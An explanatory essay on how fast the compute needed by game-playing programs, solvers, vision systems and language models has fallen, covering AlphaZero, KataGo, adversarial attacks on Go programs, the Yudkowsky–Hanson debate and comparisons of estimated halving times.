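Hernandez and Brown estimated that AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero, its Go-only predecessor, with an eighth of the training compute about a year later. The full AlphaZero run used 4.4 times less compute, and it reached AlphaGo Zero's level after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps. The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of $4.4 \times 700/390 \approx 8$, a halving time of four months.

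The 4.4 is uncertain. Published compute figures for AlphaZero's Go run alone differ fourfold. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, puts it at about 41 TPU-years, while *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) gives roughly 1.5 million TPU-hours, or about 170 TPU-years. The AlphaGo Zero figure is also unclear. Silver and colleagues compared AlphaZero with a version trained for three days, but DeepMind eventually trained the program for over a month, and Hernandez and Brown do not specify which version's compute they used.

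Their other figure from games shows an even faster gain, and it comes from OpenAI Five, a program that learned the team video game Dota 2 by self-play. Two months after its main match, OpenAI reached the same skill from scratch with one-fifth of the compute, which means the compute needed halved every 25 days. But the original training had lasted ten months, during which the publisher changed the game's balance about every two weeks. Some of the original compute went into relearning the changing game, and the second run avoided this by training only on the final version. Hernandez and Brown caution that both figures cover short periods and mostly reflect the work of single research groups. They put these rates in a different regime from their results for image recognition and translation.

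The largest reduction in training compute came from outside the big laboratories. Wu's Go program KataGo became stronger than ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, after training for 19 days on about 27 GPUs. ELF was trained on 2,000 GPUs of the same type for about two weeks. Wu estimated that KataGo needed about 50 times less compute, based on a rough count of network evaluations in self-play, weighted by network size. The reduction was at least tenfold compared with Leela Zero, a volunteer project.

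Wu also removed the main techniques one at a time, in runs of about two days, and measured how much longer training took to reach the same strength.

| Technique | Scope | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Search most moves briefly and a random minority deeply, and record only the deep searches | General | 1.37-fold |
| Make the search try unlikely moves, then remove those extra tries from the training targets | General | 1.25-fold |
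| Give each part of the network a summary of the whole board | General | 1.60-fold |
| Also predict the opponent's reply | General | 1.30-fold |
| Also predict the final score and who will own each point on the board | Go-specific | 1.65-fold |
| Supply Go concepts, such as how close a group of stones is to capture | Go-specific | 1.55-fold |

The general techniques together give about a 3.6-fold saving and the Go-specific ones about 2.6-fold. Multiplied, they give about 9.1-fold, which leaves a factor of more than five in the 50-fold saving unexplained. Wu suspected that the short runs understated some techniques, whose benefits were still growing when the runs ended, and that differences in infrastructure and implementation explained some of the rest. Using another team's replication as the baseline can therefore overstate the gain from better techniques, because part of the 50-fold saving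 may just reflect ELF's inefficiency.

### Why a jump is not a trend

Multiplying AlphaZero's eightfold reduction in compute by KataGo's 50-fold reduction gives a 400-fold reduction within about three years of AlphaGo Zero, which again implies a halving time of around four months. With Leela Zero as the baseline, the total is 80-fold and the halving time is just under six months. Either way, the rapid gains in Go extended beyond one pair of papers, but they all came soon after the first success, when there was unusually large room to reduce compute.

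Suppose the eightfold gain in the first year had been followed by only a threefold gain over the next five. The total gain would be 24-fold in six years, with the compute needed halving about every 16 months. A forecaster who had extrapolated the first year's gain would have expected more than 260,000-fold. Hernandez and Brown note that Go needed only that threefold gain to keep ahead of image recognition over the six years.

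The first team to get a method working has little reason to make it efficient, and some of the waste can be removed only once. AlphaGo Zero generated its training games with the best network so far, and a new network had to beat the old one by a set margin before replacing it. AlphaZero dropped this test and updated a single network continuously. Network size may have been a much bigger source of waste. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) extrapolated from Connect Four and Pentago and found that, for the same training compute, networks up to a hundred times larger would have made AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero stronger. It also found that both programs kept training long after their progress had slowed sharply. Go and chess are much bigger games, so the extrapolation may not hold, and smaller networks have the advantage of running faster during play. If it does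 hold, choosing the right network size would save a large amount of compute once, with no further savings from the same change.

Atari video games provide a longer record. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, collected published training curves for programs that learned these games from the screen and the score. The number of frames of play needed to match DQN's 2015 median score across 57 games, measured relative to human players, halved about every 11 months. For targets set by later and mostly stronger programs, the halving time ranged from 10 to 18 months.

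These halving times measure experience, not compute. A program can learn from fewer frames by using a larger network or by training on each frame several times, but both require more compute. Meanwhile, the largest projects went from using 200 million frames per game to 90 billion. Dorner attributed roughly half the improvement in top scores to the extra frames and the other half to the combination of better algorithms and more compute.

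Progress in Atari was uneven, with almost none in 2016. In 2017 researchers began training programs to predict the whole range of possible future scores instead of just the average, and several improvements followed quickly. The best result for the full set of games dated from 2018, and Dorner found nothing better in 2020. Two of the biggest gains in learning from very little play came in 2019 from a 2017 program with different settings, which suggests that researchers had simply started paying attention to that problem.

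Dorner's main estimates count every relevant publication, whether or not it improved on the record, because an estimate based only on records would miss periods without improvement. When the few improvements had all come early, fitting only the records gave a short doubling time despite a long stagnation afterward. The AlphaZero and OpenAI Five figures are the most extreme cases of this problem, since each rests on a single improvement.

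### Do the savings carry over from Go to chess?

Silver and colleagues used the same AlphaZero algorithm, network design and settings for chess, shogi and Go, adjusting only the amount of random exploration to suit the number of legal moves. They trained a separate network for each game, so knowledge learned in one game did not carry over to the others.

Methods for making training cheaper seem to transfer less completely. Braun set out to build the strongest possible self-play chess program with eight consumer graphics cards in two and a half days, and drew heavily on KataGo. The final run cost $43.20 in rented hardware, excluding the experiments needed to develop the training method. It used about a hundredth of AlphaZero's chip-time for chess, but the chips are very different and nobody has measured the two programs on a common scale.

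Braun dropped the first technique in Wu's table, the mix of brief and deep searches. It helps in Go because a game often lasts more than 250 moves and yields only one result to learn from, so brief searches let the program finish more games. Braun's chess games were shorter, averaging about 104 moves counting both sides, and the network was already learning to predict results well. With a quarter of the moves searched deeply, the brief searches used 43% of the search effort on positions that the program discarded as primary training examples. They also left the graphics cards partly idle, because once they finished, too few deep searches remained to keep the cards busy. Braun's case rests on this reasoning and on speed measurements rather than on a match between programs trained with and without the technique, so it is weaker evidence than Wu's comparisons.

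Braun's chess program kept the other three general techniques in some form. Its network receives a summary of the whole board, its search has to try unlikely moves, and the network learns to predict the preferred reply. If each technique saved as much in chess as it did in Go, together they would reduce the training compute 2.6-fold, but nobody has shown that they save this much. The board summary appeared to speed up learning but made no clear difference to final strength, and Braun did not isolate the gains from the other two.

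Braun also kept KataGo's practice of starting with a small, fast network and replacing it with a larger one. Switching from a small network to a medium one worked repeatedly, but a still larger network brought no clear improvement. Chess has no territory, so it has no direct equivalent of the Go-specific technique of predicting who will own each point. Braun instead had the network predict how long the game would last.

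Braun also briefly considered tuning the chess program's settings on small Go boards, where games are short and experiments take less compute. In exploratory games, the first player had a large advantage and the network quickly learned to predict results, so Braun judged that good settings for small-board Go were unlikely to suit chess. Both games have complete information, two players and an undisputed winner, and the same algorithm masters both. If a 50-fold saving in one shrinks by an unmeasured amount in the other, a forecaster should expect even less of it to carry over to unrelated work.

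### Can one rate span a change of method?

All these comparisons are between closely related programs. Over a longer period, Go programs changed their basic method twice. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on game-playing programs, describes how Monte Carlo tree search replaced exhaustive look-ahead from 2006. Neural networks seemed too slow and inaccurate to be useful in games until faster graphics chips made them practical around 2013. Calculating a single halving time for Go requires estimating how much compute an old program would have needed to match AlphaGo.

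Eliezer Yudkowsky, who researches the risks of advanced AI, raised this problem in a December 2021 essay on Cotra's forecast. In Cotra's model, the compute needed for a fixed task halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky argued that, at this rate, 2006 methods should have been able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute, which he found implausible.

The history of Go supports Yudkowsky here. Plaat recalls that programs had been stuck at strong amateur level for years before AlphaGo. Thompson and colleagues found that the computing power used by Go programs had nearly doubled every year since 1990. At that pace, programs stuck for four years would have ended up using nearly 16 times as much compute without reaching professional strength.

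*Biological Anchors*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reproduces part of the argument that followed in the comments. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, defended forecasts that focus on compute. He argued that compute had grown by many orders of magnitude and research labor by only a few, and that much software progress depended on hardware, because more compute allows more experiments and makes compute-intensive methods worth using. His evidence included the chess experiments that Christiano had commissioned. Vanessa Kosoy asked whether the classical search used in chess engines could match AlphaGo with any reasonable advantage in compute, or whether a 1960s-style chatbot could compete with GPT-3 at any scale.

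Mark Xu replied that every algorithm has an "effective compute regime", a range in which more compute makes it better. Above that range, the gains shrink quickly. Within an old method's range, a new method may not be much better. Xu guessed a factor of about ten for AlphaGo over classical search. The new method's main advantage is that it keeps improving with more compute after the old one has stopped. Xu would credit most of the resulting improvement to hardware, even though the new algorithm made the extra hardware useful.

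Jones's Hex experiments provide some support for this picture. Each network's strength levelled off as training continued, but larger networks then overtook it, so the best result at each level of compute rose smoothly as compute increased. However, the networks all used the same method and differed only in size.

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke also tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine with an AlphaZero-style neural network. It played at about 3,000 Elo on a 200 MHz Pentium, a processor from the 1990s. Stockfish 8 reached the same level with about half the compute. The two methods were therefore close at low compute, as Xu's account predicts, with the newer one slightly worse. But AlphaZero beat Stockfish on powerful hardware, and Silver and colleagues found that it gained more from extra thinking time. Hardware explains part of this reversal, since neural networks run poorly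 on ordinary processors.

If curves for different methods can cross, no single number describes how much more efficient one method is than another. The ratio $s(L)$, the old method's compute divided by the new one's at level $L$, would be about a half for Stockfish 8 and Leela at 3,000 Elo and above 1 at higher levels. The ratio has no useful value at a level the old method can't practically reach. For example, a program could in principle play perfect Go by searching every possible game, but it would need an absurd amount of compute. Hernandez and Brown acknowledge that such comparisons can produce astronomical numbers that don't mean much, and recommend studying the whole curve of performance against compute instead.

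A forecaster might try to avoid this by comparing each method with its successor at a level both can reach and multiplying the ratios, but the result depends on the level chosen for each comparison. If Stockfish 8 and Leela were compared at 3,000 Elo, the switch to neural networks would count as a twofold loss of efficiency.

This matters for the compute-requirement model because the model starts from $R$, the compute needed for transformative AI with base-year methods. If those methods level off before they reach that target, $R$ has no useful value for a halving time to reduce. Xu's account replaces $R$ with the compute needed by whichever method is best when that much compute becomes available. This helps a forecaster only if performance rises smoothly with compute even when the method changes, and Kosoy saw no reason why it should. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, thought software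 might change the hardware needed for human-level AI by more than 20 orders of magnitude, and much less predictably than hardware advances.

The regressions by Thompson and colleagues are a rough test of whether performance rises smoothly. They mix hardware and software progress, which makes them unreliable for estimating halving times, but Xu's account is about that combined progress. Computing power explained much less of the variation in strength in Go than in chess, and Go had the sharper changes of method. Some of the poor fit in Go may come from leaving out training compute, which makes AlphaGo look like a larger leap for its computing power than it was.

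## What do chess and Go have that most other work lacks?

Chess and Go are unusually easy for a program to learn. *AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI* (2018) places Go in the simplest category of AI problems because nothing in it is random or hidden, and games are easy to simulate and score. According to the essay, Go's only challenge is its huge number of possible moves. Scientific research and business have few of these properties, so they probably need far more compute than a game does. But that doesn't mean the compute they need falls at a different rate.

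Suppose that some kind of work needs $k$ times as much compute as a game, because the game has convenient features that the work lacks. If $g$ is the yearly rate at which efficiency improves, then

$$g_{\text{game}} = g_{\text{work}} + \frac{d \ln k}{dt}$$

When $k$ is constant, the last term is zero, so a game that always needs a thousand times less compute than the work has the same halving time. But if the advantage grows from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold over ten years and the work's halving time is 24 months, the game's is about 14 months. A feature of games therefore biases the rate only if the advantage it gives grows, most likely because the feature speeds up research. Compute-requirement models estimate the requirement separately, so a modeller who borrows only a rate from games needs to know whether $k$ changes, but not how large it is.

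### An exact and cheap simulator

A chess program can try a move, get the exact resulting position and take the move back, all with very little compute. It doesn't have to learn the effects of its moves, and its developers can generate as many training games as their computing power allows. A program that plans chemistry experiments has to rely on an approximate simulation, which may be wrong, or wait for laboratory results. This difference could enormously raise the compute needed without affecting how fast that requirement falls over time.

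The simulator also speeds up research on the programs, and that does affect the rate of improvement. Stockfish's developers test each change over thousands of games because small gains are hard to distinguish from chance. A change worth 2 Elo raises the expected score only from 50% to about 50.3%, though fifty such changes add up to 100 Elo. If 60% of games are draws, it takes about 48,000 games for a 2 Elo difference to reach two standard errors. At 20 seconds a game, that is 11 days on one processor core or about 16 minutes on a thousand.

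Nobody could run 48,000 comparable drug trials or company mergers to check whether a program's advice had slightly improved. Its developers would notice large improvements but miss most of the small ones, which would slow their progress. They could recover some of that speed by testing on a substitute that takes less time and money, as developers of language models do when they check how well a small model predicts text. How much this helps depends on how well results on the substitute predict results on the real work.

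### An unambiguous result

Chess and Go have a checkable reward, meaning a training signal that a machine can compute reliably. A computer can determine who won each game, so training can run for weeks without human judges. The signal is also sparse, because each game yields only one result. KataGo's creator, David Wu, says in the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that the part of the network that predicts the winner therefore learns more slowly than the part that judges moves. He gives this as one reason KataGo mixes brief and deep searches.

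A clear result also lets researchers see which of two programs is better and gives them something to compete over. Grace thought competitions probably steer effort toward specific, measurable benchmarks. Most software developers also want their programs to be general, easy to use and simple to maintain, and they give up some speed for this. Grace pointed out that it isn't obvious how this affects relative improvement. If developers always give up half the possible speed, the rate of improvement is the same as if they gave up none. The trade-off affects the rate only if their priorities change.

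Researchers can take years to establish whether a finding was correct, and longer to agree on whether it was important. A company's profits depend on the economy and its rivals as well as its own decisions. Developers without a reliable score can spend months improving the wrong thing, which slows progress on what they care about even if their published measure rises. Some work outside games does have checkable results, such as proofs that a computer can verify and code that has to pass tests.

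### Opponents supplied by self-play

A program learns very little from an opponent that always wins or always loses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a new program from scratch to beat KataGo. An untrained network loses almost every game against KataGo, so they first trained the program against an earlier, weaker version and moved to stronger ones as it improved. Self-play provides this progression automatically, because the opponent is always as strong as the learner. This saves compute and removes the need for records of human games.

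Once every leading program uses self-play, the saving is the same for all of them and no longer affects the rate. A rate measured across the switch to self-play includes the saving as a single large drop that looks like part of a trend. The rapid fall in training compute just after AlphaZero is also misleading, partly because, as Wu explains in the Go Magic interview, DeepMind deliberately left out game-specific improvements and more complex algorithms to show that the plain method was enough to beat older programs.

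A program can't learn biology by playing against a copy of itself, because neither copy has information about how a cell will respond to a new drug. A business has competitors, but simulating them doesn't produce realistic customers. In both cases the missing information has to come from the outside world, and it can be collected only as fast as events there produce it.

### A goal that never changes

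The goal of chess has been checkmate since the first chess programs were written, so a program never has to relearn what counts as winning. OpenAI Five, by contrast, had to adjust whenever the publisher of Dota 2 changed the game's balance. This stability saves some compute, but it probably helps research more, because programmers can keep using and building on a good search technique from the 1980s for decades.

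Image classification is different, because researchers moved on to harder tasks as they mastered the easier ones. In the comments on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano concludes that a constant measure of performance slightly changes the task but mostly just makes the data cleaner. That is plausible for images, since methods that worked on the old tasks usually helped with the new ones. It is less plausible for business, where rivals copy a successful strategy until it stops giving an advantage, or for science, where the remaining questions may be harder than the ones already answered. Methods could improve quickly in either field while the compute needed for the next useful result hardly fell.

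### Short games with everything visible

A chess or Go player sees the whole position, so a program doesn't have to guess at hidden information. The games are still large. Wu says in the interview that nobody has rigorously proved the best play on a Go board larger than 5×5, or possibly 5×6. Wu's set of recommended openings for the 9×9 board took months of computing and still contains many positions that KataGo gives a 70% chance of winning, whereas in a solved game each would be a certain win or loss.

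Hidden information makes a game harder and may call for a different learning method. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) gives two examples. The program that beat professional poker players used counterfactual regret minimization, which gradually shifts toward choices that would have done better in earlier rounds. Researchers then developed another method that can handle Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces. Stratego has $10^{175}$ times as many possible lines of play as Go. Programs have made good progress in games with hidden information, and there is no clear reason why the compute needed should fall more slowly there than in games with full information.

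The time it takes to get a result matters more for the rate of improvement. A game of a few hundred moves is over quickly, so the program soon gets feedback on its choices, and the developer can soon tell whether a change to the program worked. A company that enters a new market may wait five years for the outcome, and by then many other things have changed, so even a perfectly clear result would be of little use for testing small improvements. Managers and scientists can shorten the wait by watching early indicators, but then they again risk measuring the wrong thing.

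### Was chess chosen because its progress was steady?

When these features affect the rate of progress, they mostly make it faster in games than in other work. In the comments on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, a critic of Christiano's chess project argued for a bias in the other direction. The critic reasoned that a long history implies slow progress, since computers would have finished with an easier problem sooner. Anyone who looks for consistent data will also avoid fields in which one breakthrough changed everything. The critic thought that some problems had improved almost entirely through hardware, while in others a single paper had cut the compute needed by 20 orders of magnitude. That chess is easy to measure is no reason to think that transformative AI lies at the same point between these extremes.

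Grace warned of the opposite bias, because qualities that are easy to measure may improve faster than vaguer ones, particularly when developers use the measure to guide their work. Grace's example was voice recognition, where accuracy in one setting is easier to measure than the range of settings in which the software works well. Progress on well-defined measures will therefore tend to exceed the progress people care about.

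Choosing examples after the fact makes this worse. Grace studied programs for Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true. Their performance in regular competitions improved by 5% to 15% a year, but retrospective surveys, which used problems chosen afterward, showed much faster progress. Chess is less affected by this problem because researchers chose it long before they knew how quickly programs would improve.

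These two biases push the estimate in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Both could be real, because they concern different comparisons. Chess may have progressed more slowly than a typical computing problem, while Elo rose faster than harder-to-measure qualities of chess programs, such as how well they explain a move to a learner.

Christiano replied that very few huge breakthroughs had come in problems that people already cared about. Usually someone had found the big savings before the problem mattered. The critic had described chess as "a slow accumulation of little tricks", and Christiano said the same was true of machine learning. Christiano accepted that board games are a selected sample, because they offer an obvious simple approach, so progress on them started early. Christiano suggested studying several fields, including satisfiability and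 factoring large numbers, and was willing to offer similar prizes for those. Someone who learned facts about many fields would probably predict a new one better than someone who dismissed each of them as unrepresentative.

This is a good answer to the claim about 20 orders of magnitude, for which the critic gave no examples. It is less convincing for Go, where people cared about the problem for decades and a new method then took programs to a level that the old methods couldn't practically reach. The argument about long histories is also weaker than it looks, because researchers have been trying to build general AI since the 1950s and made partial progress for most of that time. A problem with a long, unfinished record may therefore be a better comparison than one that computers mastered in a few years.

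### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

The most prominent argument over whether Go is informative about general intelligence took place between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson in October 2017, just after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. They had disagreed for years about whether a single AI system could rapidly overtake the rest of the world, which they called "foom". Hanson expected AI to advance through accumulated knowledge and specialized components from many companies, while Yudkowsky put more weight on architecture, the basic design of the system.

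In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) took the program as evidence for his side of that debate. It had a simpler design than the original AlphaGo, with one neural network instead of two. It became superhuman after three days of self-play without using any human games, so centuries of accumulated Go knowledge had turned out to be unnecessary. A single laboratory had also pulled far ahead. Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, but pointed out that people had the same closed system and still took centuries to learn to play it well. He argued that anyone who thought the real world would be different should openly state their assumption that it contains facts AI can't learn quickly, however fast it thinks.

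Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one of many simple, general tools in computer science that give superhuman results on particular tasks, such as sorting lists and linear regression. He argued that most real problems require complicated combinations of such tools, and that managing the complexity is usually the hard part. He considered a program that does one task with one simple tool very weak evidence about systems that do everything. He thought the complexity of broadly capable systems, such as the human brain, would be better evidence. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* lists things that could change his mind, including large single innovations that greatly improve a system's performance and important differences in design between human and other primate brains.

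Later developments have favored Yudkowsky on simplicity. The Transformer, one fairly simple design, now underlies language models that write code, translate and solve mathematical problems, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each field needs its own tool. But those models depended on accumulated human knowledge, learned from an enormous amount of writing, which AlphaGo Zero did not need. On this point, Hanson's doubt about extrapolating from a self-contained game was reasonable.

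The three days of training are evidence of how much compute Go needs, but not of the halving time. Go needed so little in large part because it has closed rules and a ready supply of opponents. However, if a single design can learn most kinds of work, improving that design lowers the compute needed for all of them at once, and a rate measured in one field becomes more useful for forecasting the others.

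### What a high rating can hide

Elo gives each player one number, which implies that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should usually beat C. Wang and colleagues found an exception by training a program, called an adversary, against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary had access to the network's move ratings for any position, but not to its parameters. Trained with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, it won over 97% of its games against KataGo searching deeply enough to be superhuman. Under the Elo formula, that win rate would place the adversary about 600 points above KataGo, yet it loses to amateurs.

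The adversary wins by luring KataGo into forming a group of stones that loops back on itself, then surrounding and capturing the group. Go groups survive by enclosing empty points called eyes. Wu describes a rule of thumb that an eye is false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. The rule usually works but breaks down for groups in a loop. Such groups are rare in self-play, so KataGo's network evaluates them like ordinary groups and gets them wrong. People can usually learn the exception from a few examples, and human experts have used the attack to beat several superhuman programs. The adversary won 72% of games even when KataGo searched ten million continuations per move.

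Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had already added hand-written positions with looped groups to its training. For the second, the researchers trained a copy of KataGo over nine rounds in which an adversary searched for attacks and the copy learned to resist them. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighborhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

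| Defence | New attack | Continuations searched per move by the defender | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Larger looped group | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Looped group, by the last adversary from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Looped group, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
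| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The same separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Looped group in a crowded position | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, as the 4% shows, but none was reliable. KataGo could learn to resist a known attack with fairly little compute, but then lost to variations that people find no harder to handle than the original. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. The transformer was vulnerable too, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause. In self-play, a program's opponent shares its misjudgments and so rarely exploits them. Self-play makes training inexpensive, but it may also leave these gaps.

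A newer network design seems to resist the attack better, but its test was easier than the one earlier defences failed. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju and colleagues (2024) alternated convolutional and transformer layers in one network. In 720 games from openings that already contained a looped group, the original adversary's success rate fell from 70% against a purely convolutional network to 24% against the mixed one. They didn't train a new adversary against the mixed network, which is what defeated the earlier defences. In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is still unsolved.

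Ordinary play can also make a program's lead look smaller than its rating suggests. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo by two games to one (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026). Shin started each game with a two-stone advantage. He also had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and couldn't compute during his turns (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). In the second game he protected his early lead by keeping the position simple, with no sign of the looped-group trick. Three games under such lopsided conditions are weak evidence of the exact gap, but they illustrate that a lead in Elo is hard to translate into anything else.

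The efficiency records for Go therefore describe the compute needed to do well against ordinary opponents. No leading program has clearly reached a level of play that nobody could exploit with little effort, so there is no halving time to measure for that target. Yet Tseng and colleagues point out that Go should be a favorable case for reliability, because its programs are far stronger than people and an attacker can only make legal moves. For work in which one serious mistake can outweigh many good decisions, a forecaster would need to know how fast the compute for reliable performance is falling, which Elo doesn't measure.

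## How do rates from games compare with rates elsewhere?

Halving times in chess run from about ten months to nearly four years, which is typical for computing. Outside games, estimates range from a few months for recent language models to about six years for linear programming. Much of the variation is within fields, where the rate for one kind of software can be fast or slow depending on the period and the target level.

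### Solvers

Solvers are the programs most similar to chess engines. They search for answers to mathematical problems and do nearly all their computing when someone runs them. Linear programming finds the quantities that maximize or minimize a total within given limits, such as the shipments that supply a set of shops at the lowest cost. Mixed-integer programming is harder because some of the quantities, such as the number of trucks, have to be whole numbers.

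For mixed-integer programming, Hernandez and Brown use data from Robert Bixby, who ran successive releases of commercial solvers on 1,892 real problems using the same hardware. The software doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, a gain of several hundred thousand-fold, while chips improved about 1,500-fold. Bixby headed a company that sells such software, so he had a reason to show large gains. But he also stopped every search at 30,000 seconds, which made the oldest programs look better than they were.

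*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a later comparison, by Koch and colleagues, that gives a much slower rate. Between about 2001 and 2020, better algorithms made solvers 50 times faster at mixed-integer programming and 9 times faster at linear programming, which means halving times of about 3.4 and 6 years.

Progress may have slowed. Ho and colleagues also cite a speedup of over a thousandfold in linear programming software between 1988 and 1995, which means solving time halved about every eight months. But the 50-fold average understates progress on the hardest problems. In one recent benchmark, 62% of the problems used to take more than 24 hours and now take 104 seconds on average, a speedup of at least 800-fold, though some of it may come from faster hardware.

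For Boolean satisfiability (SAT), Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran a test much like the one Christiano wanted for chess. They put 2019 solvers on 1999-era computers and solvers from the early 2000s on 2019 computers. The two combinations solved similar numbers of problems, so software had improved about as much as hardware. If hardware doubled in speed every two years, the compute needed also halved about every two years. However, Koch and colleagues put the hardware gain over almost the same period at only 20-fold, which would mean a halving time of about four and a half years. The competition results that Grace studied imply a halving time of between 5 and 14 years.

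Algorithms for many problems don't improve at a steady rate. According to a summary by Ho and colleagues, Sherry and Thompson surveyed over 100 families of algorithms. For problems with a million inputs, between 30% and 43% of the families had improved faster than hardware, while many others had stagnated.

### Image recognition and translation

Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet result is more relevant to forecasts because it measures training compute. They found that the compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. They worried that this rate would depend heavily on the target accuracy, so they also tried the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a network from 2015, and found a halving time of 17 months.

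Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* summarizes a later analysis that fitted a statistical model to about a hundred vision systems and found a halving time of nine months. The same analysis found that halving times differed more than tenfold between 60% and 88% accuracy, so the close match between 16 and 17 months may have been a coincidence.

Small training choices also affect the measured gain. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule for lowering the newer networks' learning rate, which often raised measured efficiency two- to fourfold without noticeably changing final accuracy. If the 44-fold gain were four times smaller, the halving time would be two years instead of 16 months.

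In translation, the Transformer matched a 2014 system with 61 times less training compute three years later, which is a halving every six months.

Every task measured in these results had attracted heavy investment, and researchers agreed that it had seen large progress. Hernandez and Brown expected similar rates on other tasks that met both conditions. They left open what would happen on the rest, such as certain reasoning tasks, where the techniques behind the AlexNet gain might save very little compute.

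Reasoning now meets both conditions. Genewein and colleagues list recent AI work that includes hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check. But a task gets onto such a list only after AI has made progress on it, so the measured rates still come from a selected group. A forecaster can't tell from them whether AI will also make progress on a task like managing a hospital.

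### How researchers estimate rates for language models

A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and its loss measures how badly it does so. Loss falls as developers add parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, or train on more text. Ho and colleagues added time to this relationship. With $N$ for parameters, $D$ for the amount of training text and $t$ for years since a base year, their equation is essentially

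$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-\alpha_y t} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-\beta_y t}$$

The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how much a bigger model or more text helps. The rates $\alpha_y$ and $\beta_y$ describe how much loss falls each year with both held fixed, which the equation credits to better methods. The number of parameters needed for a given first term therefore halves every $h_N = (\alpha/\alpha_y)\ln 2$ years, and the text needed has a similar halving time, $h_D$. Training compute is roughly proportional to $N \times D$, so its halving time $h$ satisfies

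$$\frac{1}{h} = \frac{1}{h_N} + \frac{1}{h_D}$$

For instance, if the number of parameters needed halved every 24 months and the amount of text needed halved every 12, the compute needed would halve every 8 months. Fitting the equation to about 180 models from 2012 to 2023 gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months.

The equation assumes that all laboratories use the same methods at any given time. If laboratories with more compute also had better methods, the fit can misattribute the improvement. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho, the study's first author, cites Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. Ho calls this potentially devastating for the estimate.

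A simpler approach is to choose a capability level and track the least training compute that any model has needed to reach it. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) does this for models from 2023 to 2025 and finds that the compute needed fell 16- to 60-fold a year, halving every two to three months. The trend for each capability level is based on few models, so one unusual release can change the estimated rate a lot.

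Catching up to an existing capability is also easier than reaching it first. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of a larger model, BERT, using 3% of its training compute. But distillation doesn't let a developer go beyond the best existing model. The first transformative system will have no stronger system to imitate, so catch-up rates probably overstate how fast its compute requirement is falling.

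The sixfold yearly gain in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* comes from combining scores on 38 tests into a single capability scale. The paper assumes that a model's capability $C_m$ depends on its training compute $F_m$ as

$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b$$

Here $k$ is the capability gained from a given proportional increase in compute, and $b$ is the quality of the methods. The paper estimated $k$ from families of models built with the same methods, then calculated how fast $b$ rose among leading models. Efficiency grew each year by a factor of $e^{\Delta b/k} = e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$, so the compute needed for a given capability halved every 4.6 months.

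This is the same calculation as converting Elo into compute by dividing by 143. In both, a small error in the conversion rate changes the result a lot, because the rate is in the exponent. The value of $k$ was estimated from three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Taken separately, the families imply gains of 4-, 5- and 20-fold a year, and their error bars extend from no gain to 50-fold.

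### The rates side by side

In the table, "running" refers to the compute a finished program uses, such as the compute a chess engine uses during play. The rows are ordered from the slowest rate to the fastest.

| Task | Period | Target level | Compute | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | About 2001–2020 | Same problems | Running | 6 years |
| Chess | 1995–2016 | 1995 computer champion | Running | 3.7 years |
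| Mixed-integer programming | About 2001–2020 | Same problems | Running | 3.4 years |
| SAT | 1999–2019 | Same number of problems solved | Running | About 2 years, if hardware doubled every two |
| Go before neural networks | Three decades to 2013 | Amateur play | Running | About 2 years, very rough |
| Chess | 2013–2021 | Stockfish 13 in very fast games | Running | 19 months |
| Image recognition | 2012–2019 | AlexNet | Training | 16 months |
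| Mixed-integer programming | 21 years to about 2012 | Same problems, with a time limit | Running | 13 months |
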